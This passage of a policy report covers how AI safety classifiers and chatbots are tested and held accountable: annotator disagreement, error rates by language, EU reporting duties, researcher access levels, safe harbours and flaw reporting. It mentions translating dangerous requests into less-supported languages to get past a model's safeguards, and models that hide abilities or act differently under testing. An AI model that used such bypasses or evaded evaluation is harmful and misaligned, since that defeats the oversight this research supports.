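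These models may label a risk as safe if the policy doesn't cover it, as *SingGuard* (2026) acknowledges about its own model. They are also slower, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. For subjects such as self-harm, the company therefore uses a fast classifier to pick out anything that might be relevant, then a reasoning model to judge it. In some launches, such reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power.

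A classifier's written explanations are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave several models definitions of abusive slurs and of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The models repeated the wording of the definitions in their explanations whether they classified a slur as abusive or reclaimed, and two of them made more mistakes than they had without the definitions. A regulator should therefore test a classifier's decisions and not rely on its explanations.

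### Why annotators disagree

The labels used to train and test a classifier come from people who often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed a public collection of about 20,000 posts, each of which three annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Annotators had also marked the words that justified their choice. When one chose "hate speech" and another "offensive", they had usually marked much the same words, so they probably understood the post in the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech.

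Some disagreements between annotators are easier to fix than others. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that could both be right, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations, which clearer instructions may not resolve.

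People's judgements of harm also depend on whether a text is about their own group. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts from 828 people in the United States. Half the labels on each post came from members of the group it was about. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but in posts about Asian people they tended to miss harm that members recognised.

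Existing moderation tools matched the group members' judgement on 63.6% of posts on average, and on 59.6% when the posts came with a surrounding conversation. About 40% of the posts in the collection were toxic, so a tool that flagged nothing would have scored about 60%.

Most developers settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which can exclude a minority's view almost completely. If one annotator in ten belongs to the targeted group and five randomly chosen annotators label each post, group members hold a majority on fewer than 1% of posts, so a coded threat that only they recognise will almost always enter the training data labelled as harmless. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practices, cites research in which changing the panel's members altered 14% of toxicity decisions.

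A classifier's overall accuracy can hide a large gap between posts that annotators agree on and posts they dispute. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on majority labels that was 69% accurate overall, but it was right on about 80% of undisputed posts and only 58% of disputed ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the "right" answer on a disputed post often depends on one annotator's vote.

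Annotators recruited from the targeted group don't all give the same answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label 300 posts containing slurs against their own group. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews suggested that personal history explained some of the differences, and annotators often couldn't tell who had written a post. The volunteers came from networks of AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities as a whole.

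A provider can preserve differences in judgment between groups by storing how each group voted instead of only the winning label. If five of six outsiders see no harm in a message but four of six group members would report it, the system can send similar messages to a reviewer.

### What moving the threshold does

Raising the threshold lets more harmless text through but also misses more abuse. The same threshold can also affect groups differently. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences looked like hate, for instance because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. The harmful ones expressed hate without slurs or open insults. One system, a toxicity classifier with its threshold at 0.5, made very different errors in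 Portuguese and French:

| | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% |
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% |

This classifier would block more legitimate speech in Portuguese and leave French speakers more exposed to abuse. The provider could set a separate threshold for each language, but that would mostly trade one kind of error for the other, because the classifier is poor at distinguishing hateful sentences from harmless ones. Given one of each, it scored the hateful sentence higher only 62% of the time in Portuguese and 53% in French, compared with 50% for random guessing.

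Adding an exception to a written policy can have much the same effect as raising the threshold. Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a Google safety model, that reclaimed language doesn't violate the rule. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for abusive ones, so it blocked legitimate speech less often but was at greater risk of missing abuse. A provider that adds an exception for quoted slurs should check whether more abuse now gets through.

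### Languages and dialects

Newer and larger models do better in most languages, but not in all. Sabadin and colleagues also tested two multilingual safety models from 2025, Qwen3Guard (in its version with 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard:

| | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
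| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard missed more than three quarters of the hateful Hindi sentences, but a provider that published only false positives could still present Hindi as the language it treats best. PolyGuard missed very few of the hateful English sentences, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it, so it might well block the colleague's complaint.

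In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was clearly worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful from harmless sentences. The test was deliberately hard, and the safety models were built to check chatbot requests rather than moderate hate speech, so error rates on ordinary text should be lower. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems, though the study tested only other developers' models.

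Harm detection isn't always most reliable in English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a set of tests based on African languages and cultures, PolyGuard missed more harm in English than in the other languages. The ranking of languages can therefore depend on the test, so a provider should describe the test along with the result.

Classifiers can also be less accurate on dialects of a well-resourced language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Chance and Chang ran nine systems on the 300 slur posts that community members had labelled. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from slightly below chance to weak, and was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The annotators also disagreed most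 about that slur, so the labels probably account for some of the systems' low agreement on it.

### AI judges and unfamiliar content

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so testers often have another language model grade outputs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes and offices checked how well this works. They sent prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, then compared a third model's grades with those of human annotators.

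The AI judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of replies in each of six languages, including 8.3% in French, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Disagreements of this size could badly distort measured failure rates, because humans rejected about 15% of one model's replies and 26% of the other's, averaged across languages. The exercise used few annotators per language, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

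The most common cause of disagreement between the AI judge and the human annotators was a reply that opened with a warning but still gave harmful help. In one example, a user named a man, said they had his hair, and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The reply mentioned possible legal and ethical problems but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it. A provider could therefore improve its published results by training its chatbot to add disclaimers.

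Using several AI judges doesn't remove disagreement about whether an output is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples, even when the models came from the same family.

Classifiers can also fail on content unlike their training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every safety model did worse on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 from public collections. One model's score fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, and the smallest drop was 6.5 points. The public prompts were openly harmful, but many of the new ones hid the harm in a plausible context. A regulator can therefore learn little from a well-known public test about how a classifier will handle new forms of abuse.

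### What EU law requires companies to report

The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish yearly reports on how they moderate content. According to the European Commission, the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the largest platforms to report every six months and give accuracy figures for each official language of the EU's member states.

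The Digital Services Act doesn't define "accuracy". *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the ordinary meaning, the share of correct decisions, doesn't work when harmful content is rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The law also doesn't specify which content a company should test on, or whose judgement counts as correct.

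Companies also report poorly. The Commission introduced standard templates in 2025, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that eight large platforms filed using them. All eight had problems with format, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Zornetta (2026) argues that platform disclosures must be independently verifiable and considers the audits required by the same law an important way to achieve this.

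A company can't calculate error rates from its system's records alone, because they don't show which decisions were wrong. As DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues, people have to judge a sample of the decisions. Appeals are a poor substitute because people mostly appeal when they expect to win. Reviewers outside the courts overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, but that doesn't mean half of all decisions are wrong.

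These duties may not cover the filter inside a stand-alone chatbot, because lawmakers wrote them for services that carry other people's content. The language figures exclude Arabic and Russian, which many people in the EU speak, and don't distinguish between dialects.

### What a disclosure duty should include

A better duty would apply to any provider that filters its system's outputs, and would specify which information providers must publish and which they must give only to regulators and approved testers.

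| | Public | Regulators and approved testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Text, exceptions and date | Full instructions to annotators and to the model |
| Test | Method, number of cases, who labelled them, some examples | The full test set, or a secure way to run it |
| Errors | False positives and misses at the threshold in use, by harm type, language and group | Scores and individual annotators' labels for each case |
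| Human review | Share of decisions that people checked, appeals and reversals | Samples of those decisions |
| Changes | Notice with error rates before and after | Earlier versions for comparison |

OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard shows why the details of a test matter. It gives the larger model's accuracy as 46.3% on an internal test that counted a decision as correct only if the model was right about several policies at once. If there were five independent policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about the same. OpenAI doesn't disclose the number of policies or separate false positives from misses. The report also covers 14 languages, but only on a test of general knowledge, so a buyer can't tell how well the model recognises harmful content in Bengali or Swahili.

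Providers also need to test enough cases in each language. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and the provider tests 100 cases per language, chance alone produces an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst measured error rates. A provider needs about 200 cases per language to detect one with an error rate ten points above the others, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference.

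Testing for ten harm types in the EU's 24 official languages, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases for each combination, would require 96,000 labelled cases. Few small companies could pay for that. Regulators could start with the most serious harms and the most widely used languages, and fund a shared test set for the rest.

Providers should give notice of changes to thresholds and policies, as well as new models. Moving a threshold or editing one sentence of a policy can change thousands of decisions, so a provider should rerun the same test each time and publish the old and new results. In an emergency, such as a sudden wave of abuse, it could make the change first and publish the results within a few days.

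With this information, researchers could check the provider's figures and look for harms that its tests missed. Regulators could compare providers that use the same definitions, or ask why one language has twice the error rate of another. An LGBTQ+ organisation that receives complaints about blocked messages could see how often the filter wrongly classifies quoted slurs as abuse, and cite that figure when asking for a change.

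### Testing without publishing the test

Providers may object that publication helps people evade the filter. Someone who knows the exact instructions, the threshold and the test cases can word abuse to stay just below the limit. Publishing the test set also risks benchmark contamination.

The objection is strong for test cases and thresholds but weaker for error rates, because abusers can quickly find a serious weakness by trial and error, as they could with Marlin 2. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating dangerous requests from English into less widely supported languages raised their success rate against a leading model from under 1% to 79%. Keeping such error rates secret would mainly prevent speakers of those languages from learning about the problem.

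For the sensitive material, an independent body can run the test. It writes the test cases with native speakers and members of the affected groups, and keeps the cases secret. The provider puts the exact version of its classifier, with its current policy and threshold, on a secure server. The testers run their cases and publish the error rates, without taking a copy of the classifier or showing the provider the cases. They should also send some cases through ordinary accounts to check whether the provider has supplied a better classifier than the one its customers use. Tests that involve child sexual abuse images need a body with legal permission to hold them.

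EU law already contains a similar compromise. Under Article 42, as Prighter reproduces it, a very large platform may remove information from its public risk and audit reports if publishing it would create a serious security weakness or harm users. The platform must still send the complete reports to the regulators and explain what it removed. A rule for classifiers could work the same way, provided it didn't let companies remove the error rates.

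## Giving independent researchers access to test models

A classifier's error rates describe only the filter, not how often the whole system of model, instructions and filters gives a harmful answer. To measure that, testers have to ask the system questions and count the harmful answers. Providers do this before release and sometimes publish the results, but outside researchers can test for harms the providers overlooked and check whether the published figures are still accurate.

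### Testing a chatbot's advice on medicines

Suppose a health charity hears from several callers that a chatbot told them to stop taking a prescribed drug. The charity wants to know how often this happens.

The charity starts by defining the harm. A reply counts as a failure if it tells someone to stop, skip or double a prescribed medicine without advising them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist. The charity bases this definition on likely injury because such a reply may be legal and may not break the provider's own rules.

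Next, staff write 300 questions modelled on real calls. They vary the drug, the language and how worried the person sounds. In some questions the person has already decided to stop taking the drug, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may fail on these. Staff also add 100 questions with simple, safe answers, such as whether to take a tablet with food. Without these, a chatbot that answered everything with "ask your doctor" would get a perfect score despite being unhelpful.

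A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The charity therefore sends each of the 300 risky questions ten times, always in a new conversation, and records the date, the version and the settings. Two nurses score the 3,000 replies separately, and a third settles any disagreements. The charity then publishes its definition, its method and the number of failures, as in the longer report on Marlin 2.

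### What 3,000 harmless replies prove

If the nurses found no failures in 3,000 independent replies, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

A popular service might receive 100 million similar requests a day, so a 0.1% failure rate would produce 100,000 harmful replies a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out one that high. At a failure rate of 0.01%, users would get 10,000 harmful replies a day, and a test of this size would still have a 74% chance of finding none. To lower the upper limit to 100 harmful replies a day, the charity would need about three million replies without a failure.

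The charity's replies also aren't independent, because ten answers to one question tend to resemble each other. If it asks each question *k* times, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, then *n* replies contain only about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the design of the test makes a large difference:

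| Design, 3,000 replies in total | Effective number | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 questions, asked once | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 questions, asked 10 times | 1,071 | 0.28% |
| 30 questions, asked 100 times | 144 | 2.1% |

These limits are approximate. The charity can't measure ρ from a test with no failures, so it has to use a value from earlier tests. Asking more distinct questions gives a tighter limit for the same number of replies, but repeating a question is still useful for checking a particular complaint. If a caller's question produces dangerous advice once in 100 attempts on average, asking it once would miss the problem 99% of the time, and asking it 100 times would reveal it 63% of the time.

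Scoring errors loosen the limit further. If the nurses overlook one failure in five, the 0.1% becomes 0.125%.

### Rate limits, cost and silent changes

If the charity's account allows 50 messages a day, collecting the 3,000 replies would take 60 days, and collecting three million would take 164 years. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such limits can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results.

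During those 60 days the provider may update the model without announcing it. If the update comes on day 40, the charity has 2,000 replies from the old version and 1,000 from the new one. Even if all the replies were independent, the test could only show that the new version's failure rate is at most 0.3%. If the charity doesn't know about the update, it will publish a single figure that describes neither version.

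Long conversations take much more time to test. The Raines' complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company tested almost entirely with isolated prompts. An outside researcher who wanted to avoid this by simulating 3,000 conversations of 50 messages each would need more than eight years at 50 messages a day. The work would also be expensive, because the system reprocesses the earlier conversation before each reply. Over 50 exchanges of equal length, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 exchanges' worth of text, although providers can reduce the cost by storing what the system has already processed.

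The nurses' time may cost even more than the model. If two nurses each spend one minute per reply, scoring 3,000 replies takes 100 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. An AI judge is cheaper, but the charity would still need nurses to check a sample of its grades.

Providers could cheaply remove most of the technical obstacles by giving registered researchers higher limits, keeping each major version available to them for perhaps six months after replacing it, and attaching a version identifier to every reply. Another team could then repeat the charity's test on the same model, which is the only way to find out whether a disputed result was a mistake.

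### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues write about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They divide an outside evaluator's access into use of the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box: queries before release, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | Grey-box: probabilities of the words in each reply, filter responses, further training on the evaluator's data | White-box: full view of the model's internal values and the ability to change them |
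| Information | System prompt, safeguards and their measured performance, topics covered in training | Detailed test methods, settings used in the product | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What evaluators can find | Mostly obvious weaknesses | Rarer failures and gaps in safeguards | Hidden behaviour that questions alone may miss |
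| Main security risk | Misuse of the unprotected version | Clues to the model's size and design | Reconstruction of parts of the model |

AL2 can make rare failures easier to measure. Suppose a chatbot has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous reply to a question. An evaluator who can only ask the question would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. With access to the model's probabilities, she can supply the reply and calculate its probability in a single query by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. The result is a minimum for the overall risk, because the model could give the same dangerous advice in other words.

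At AL3, evaluators can look for signs that a model conceals an ability or behaves differently during testing. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods work comes from models anyone can download.

More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. A team with one week can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal reports, and evaluators may never find some hidden behaviours by questioning the model, however long they have. In practice, time was often the scarcest resource. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

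Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account has less access than AL1 provides. She can't test the model before release, see the system prompt unless the company publishes it, or switch off a filter to learn whether the filter or the model stopped a harmful reply.

### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reasons to be careful with the deeper levels of access. An evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a real attack, or leak a list of weaknesses. Probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

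Charnock and colleagues think that companies can control most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. The model can stay on the company's servers while evaluators examine it through a restricted interface. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record every action, and staff can show the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. They therefore consider AL2 within reach of the leading companies today. This is plausible but largely untested, and some tools for examining a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

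Outside testing also takes staff time and can delay a release. Four weeks is a long time for a company whose competitors are about to release their own models. The model may also change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. A dedicated contact person and a standard agreement would reduce the time spent negotiating, and evaluators could repeat a smaller set of tests on the final version if the model has changed.

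### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The AI Office's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires providers to give evaluators "appropriate" access to models with systemic risk. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing that risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best method. If every company gave evaluators one week of access, one week could therefore count as best practice, and that standard would rise only when providers improved.

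The Code's guidance on time is firmer. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They found no company that had given more. They match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to innovative methods. They read the Code as requiring at least AL1, but acknowledge that others could interpret it differently.

The Code also requires access after release. Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. These companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train their models on the tests without permission. A company is exempt from these requirements if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed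 a full assessment.

A researcher who studies fake nudes may not get access under these rules, because they cover only systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the examples companies should consider when looking for further risks. If a company decides that its model poses no systemic risk from such material, it doesn't have to give anyone access to test for it. Specialised image generators may fall outside the rules entirely.

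### What everyday harms require

Much of the three-level scheme is still useful for medical advice, self-harm and fake intimate images. Researchers in these areas also need the system prompt, a stable version of the model, information about the filters and enough time. Filter responses would help the charity show whether a dangerous reply got past a filter or the product had no filter for that subject.

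Evaluators of weapons risks want to know the most a model can do, because a determined attacker may find a way around its safeguards. The charity, however, mainly wants to know what the product tells ordinary people with every safeguard switched on, so it mostly needs the public version. The security argument against giving the charity access to that version is weak, since any customer can already use it. Releasing a version without safeguards to hundreds of charities would create risks and would not show them what the public product tells people.

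Testing for everyday harms also requires more testers, with more varied knowledge, than testing for biological weapons, which a few specialist teams can cover. No single team can judge medical advice in Polish, slurs in Hindi and the coded language of abusive partners. For these subjects, researchers would probably find more harmful outputs if the law gave basic access to several hundred groups than if it gave deep access to five.

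### What open-weight models solve

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by downloading an open-weight model. Nobody can close the researchers' account or change the model during the test, and the researchers can inspect every internal value. Another team can download the same files and repeat the work exactly. Small models run on a good desktop computer, but the largest need hardware that many charities can't afford.

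The results may not hold for every product built on the downloaded model. A company may add a system prompt and filters that prevent the failures, or retrain the model in a way that causes new ones. Tests of open models are also weak evidence about closed products with very different training and safeguards. Flaws often transfer from one system to another, so a researcher who finds one in an open model has good reason to check closed models for it, but she still needs access to them.

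In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI cautions that checks on a base model before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when people run open-weight models on their own computers. It therefore also wants safeguards in how developers train models and how websites distribute them.

### Account bans and computer-misuse law

A provider's terms of use typically forbid generating harmful content. The charity only asks about medicines, so it is unlikely to break them. But a researcher who tests whether a generator makes fake nudes has to ask for them, which would break such terms even if everyone in her test photographs has consented. The provider's monitoring software can't easily distinguish her from an abuser, so the provider may close her account halfway through the test.

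*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implicit threat of a ban already discourages safety research. Even if a company never carries out the threat, a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account will probably choose a less risky subject.

Researchers may also fear lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime, and a company might argue that a test in breach of its terms was unauthorised. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges under this law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. A study of bad medical advice may also not count as "security research", since it involves no break-in.

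According to *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a proposal for protecting researchers, OpenAI tried to have a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

### Safe harbours

*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* asks companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow established rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects them from losing their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account. The proposal covers every kind of output that a company's terms prohibit, so it would include fake nudes and encouragement of self-harm as well as security holes.

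Existing promises are narrower or apply to fewer people:

| Promise | Who makes it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter | No legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators of models with systemic risk |
| Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor | HackerOne customers that choose to adopt it | No legal action over good-faith AI research, and limited exemptions from terms of use |
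| Safe Harbor Policy | IBM | Good-faith research into security flaws |
| Bug Bounty Program | OpenAI | Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws |

HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws in companies' systems, launched its AI safe harbour in January. Companies that adopt it also promise to support a researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests an app built on another company's model may need protection from both companies. The announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the safe harbour.

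IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and OpenAI uses similar language to invite reports. A chatbot's advice to stop taking insulin might not qualify. A law or policy that aims to uncover harmful outputs should mention them explicitly.

Of the promises to protect evaluators that well-known companies have backed, the EU Code's is probably the strongest. Evaluators keep this protection if they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. For medical advice, 30 business days seems long if the company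 does nothing in the meantime, since people may follow the advice every day.

Companies may worry that abusers will claim to be researchers after losing their accounts. They can reduce this risk by asking researchers to register before they start, describe what they will test and use a separate account. Someone who was making pictures of his neighbour couldn't invent a study afterwards. Companies shouldn't be able to use registration to veto studies, so it should take effect automatically unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing within a few days.

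### Child sexual abuse images

Making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK, even for a safety test, so no company can give permission to create them. AISI explains that most developers have therefore had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods to find out whether their models could produce such images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove these images, found more AI-made ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

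The UK has begun to create an exception. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let a minister make regulations that give a legal defence to people the government authorises to test technology for this purpose. The minister doesn't appear to have made these regulations yet. Until the minister does, a developer or charity that created an image during a test could still face prosecution.

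The government expects to authorise only a small number of organisations. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on conditions that would prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect testers' wellbeing. Testers who break the conditions could lose their authorisation, and the regulations may also make some breaches a crime. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further.

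The defence can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the responsible Home Office minister wrote in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords (Hanson, 2025). The Act accordingly lists the offences of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent and of asking someone else to create one. A test like Marlin's, which uses photographs of consenting adults, shouldn't need the defence.

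A separate offence of making or possessing an AI model designed to produce child abuse images had not yet taken effect in August. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the testing defence could allow approved organisations to possess such models to study them.

Strict licensing is sensible for tests that can create illegal images, including ones that resemble real children. An unlicensed researcher who suspects that a generator can produce such images should report the suspicion to the authorities and not try to confirm it.

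### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Suppose the charity repeats its test on four chatbots and finds that all of them give dangerous advice about the same drug. It then has to find four reporting channels and fill in four different forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some people post their findings on social media instead, where abusers can read them before the companies respond.

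In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, summarises its main demands as legal protection for researchers, a standard way of reporting flaws, and a shared system that sends each report to every affected company. Software companies already handle security holes in roughly this way, but the paper also counts harmful outputs as flaws. The paper also recommends that governments favour externally tested systems when they buy AI.

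A working version of the reporting system now exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that channels were hard to find, used incompatible categories and often failed to collect the details companies need to decide which reports are urgent. Most gave no guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

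The charity would fill in six required fields on FLARE-AI, and up to 30 more where they apply. The software then suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report, and the charity chooses among them. The first step includes a question about child sexual abuse material, and FLARE-AI directs people to the authorities without accepting the material.

FLARE-AI can't yet solve the charity's problem. When Zhu and colleagues released it as a demonstration in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Anthropic and Google advised on its development, but that doesn't commit them to acting on reports. HackerOne has also supported a programme with Anthropic that pays people for finding flaws, but it covers only Anthropic's systems, so it doesn't help if three competitors have the same problem.

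Lawmakers could require each large provider to accept reports in a common format, confirm receipt within a few days and state whether it reproduced the problem. They could also require the provider to forward a report when it knows the flaw affects others. A better form would do little without a duty to respond, because providers could ignore the reports.

### Who should choose the researchers, and who should pay

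Under the EU Code, the company selects its own evaluators after release. Published criteria limit favouritism, but a company can still write criteria that only large, well-equipped laboratories meet, or choose the applicant whose previous reports were least critical. Evaluators who hope to be invited again also have a reason to be lenient.

Researchers who test a public product through ordinary accounts do not need to go through a selection process. A safe harbour should protect anyone who registers and follows the rules, whether they work at a university, a newspaper or a victims' organisation. A law that protected only academics would exclude many of the people who first notice a problem.

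An independent body should decide who gets deeper access. It could check applicants' skills, security and conflicts of interest, and the company could object for a specific reason, such as an applicant's work for a competitor. An official body can be slow or cautious too, so it should have a deadline and publish the number of applications it rejects. Ministers are less suited to making this decision for most research, because a government may not want outsiders to test a system it uses itself. The UK scheme for abuse images is different because only the state can grant an exemption from criminal law.

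The Code makes access free for the evaluators it covers, but this would save the medicines charity relatively little because its largest cost is probably the nurses. If the company paid them, the charity would depend on the company whose product it was testing, and under the Code, evaluators are independent only if they have no financial dependence on the provider.

A levy on large providers would avoid this conflict. Each provider would pay into a fund according to its number of users, without knowing whose product a particular grant would examine. An independent body would award the money to researchers. At $40 an hour, the 100 hours of scoring would cost $4,000, so a $10 million fund could pay for 2,500 such tests a year. Small providers could be exempt from the levy but still have to accept testing.

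For abuse images, by contrast, regulations under the UK Act may require authorised testers to pay a fee that recovers the government's costs. A charity that tests an AI developer's product to protect children shouldn't have to pay for permission. The developer can easily afford the fee and could reasonably cover it.

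## Measuring how often harmful outputs occur in use

The medicines charity's test can't show how many people received dangerous advice last month, because that also depends on what people ask, how they word it and how often they try again. These habits can change quickly while the model stays the same. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that xAI's chatbot Grok posted 311,762 images on the social network X in the nine days before 31 December 2025, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Interest rose sharply when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. A test at Christmas could have shown that Grok would undress people in images on request, but not that the number of images it posted would rise fourteenfold within days.

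### What an estimate needs

To estimate how many harmful outputs a system produced, an outsider needs a count of all its outputs in the period, a random sample of them, a definition of harm, and a way of applying the definition with a known error rate. If *N* is the number of outputs and *p* the harmful share of a random sample of *n*, the estimate is *Np*, and its 95% sampling error is about

1.96 × *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

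An outsider needs the count to get beyond a percentage, and a random sample to get beyond a collection of examples. The formula accounts only for sampling error, so an estimate with a tiny sampling error can still be badly wrong if the definition is vague or the classifier is poor. In the Grok episode, for example, several groups measured the same images within a few weeks and got very different numbers.

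### How Grok's images became countable

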